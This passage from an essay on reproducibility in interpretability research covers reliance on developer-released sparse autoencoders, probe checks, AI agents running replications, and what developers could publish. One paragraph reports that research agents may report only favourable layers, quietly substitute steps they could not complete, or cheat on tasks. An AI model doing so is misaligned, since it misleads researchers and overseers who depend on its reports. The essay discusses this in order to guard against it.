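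Repeating a result on another group's SAEs tests more of the developer's choices at once. For Gemma 2 2B, a researcher can compare Google DeepMind's SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs trained by outsiders. Even if the results agree, SAEs in general may not be the right tool.

A linear probe or a direct prompt can test whether an SAE has missed something. Suppose a reviewer finds no active feature for test awareness in a model's response. If a probe trained on known examples detects test awareness, the SAE has probably missed it. If the probe finds nothing either, the negative result is more credible. Comparisons with chance also matter. In the study of data filtering, random removal often did better than the methods being tested.

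The easiest check is to list what a finding depends on. A paper might state that its main result rests on Gemma 3 27B, one Gemma Scope 2 SAE, labels from Gemini Flash Lite and scores from a Claude judge. Readers would see that Google had supplied three of the four. If somebody later found a fault in that SAE, they could use these lists to find the papers it affected.

### Replication by AI agents

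AI agents have made replication much cheaper. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that starting interpretability research often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The software behind the draft replication of Anthropic's emotion-concepts paper can run on a MacBook, and it includes instructions for Claude Code or Codex to submit the results for publication as well. Chanin has also had Claude try, on its own, to improve SAEs using artificial data whose true features are known.

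A student who would otherwise download a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have an AI agent write the code to train one, which reduces the student's dependence on developers who release SAEs. The student then depends on the agent's developer, but this dependence is easier to escape because anyone can read the code the agent wrote, correct it and run it again without the agent. A downloaded SAE, by contrast, doesn't reveal how its developer filtered the training text.

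The advantage disappears if nobody reads the code. An agent might try several layers and report only the one that worked, or quietly replace a step it could not complete. METR has collected transcripts in which agents cheated on tasks without being told to. If two companies' agents produce most replications, those replications may also share misunderstandings of a method. Lin and colleagues suspect that agents are least likely to try ideas from distant fields, such as Michael Kenney's use of a technique from systems biology to analyse attribution graphs.

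Researchers can guard against some of these problems by giving the same paper to agents from different companies and comparing the code. They could also test an agent by giving it a paper with the main result reversed, and reject the agent if it confirms the false result instead of reporting that the replication failed.

Fully open agents are not yet a substitute. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a 4-billion-parameter open agent released on 1 December 2026, but Ai2 trained it to search for information, not to run experiments. Chesterman and Loy point out that many AI research tools still rely on proprietary models hosted by companies. When a company retires one of those models, nobody can repeat the replication with the same agent, so others need to be able to check the code and results without it.

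### What developers could add to their releases

Developers could make several useful additions to their releases with little extra work. A developer that has already stored activations could train an SAE with a second seed by rerunning only the training step. It should also publish the order of the SAE's training data, because on one of Li's measures, two runs that differed only in data order disagreed almost as much as runs with different seeds.

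Checkpoints would also help. Chanin's benchmark audit used 28 checkpoints for each of its four main SAEs. Checkpoints of Gemma itself would let outsiders check whether a feature appeared during pretraining or only when Google turned the model into an assistant.

Exact filters are even easier to publish. Alibaba could publish the size cutoff for Qwen-Scope's activations, and Google DeepMind could publish the sizes of the nested dictionaries in its Matryoshka loss.

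Training text is the hardest to release, because developers may have legal and commercial reasons to withhold it. They could still list the public sources and the share of text in each language. They could also publish the preferred and rejected answers from preference training, as Ai2 did with Dolci, since these are far fewer and more directly affect how an assistant behaves.

Developers could also release stored activations instead of text. If the scaling study's results hold for larger models, 1.7 terabytes of the developer's activations would be enough for an outsider to train a new SAE for one layer of Gemma 3 27B. That would separate the effect of the text from that of the training method. But activations can reveal much of the text that produced them, so a developer with private data might refuse to release them too.

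Outside researchers do not always publish enough for others to build on their work either. Koriagin and colleagues released their measurements but not their full training code, so anyone who wants to extend the scaling study to a 27-billion-parameter model will first have to rebuild that code.
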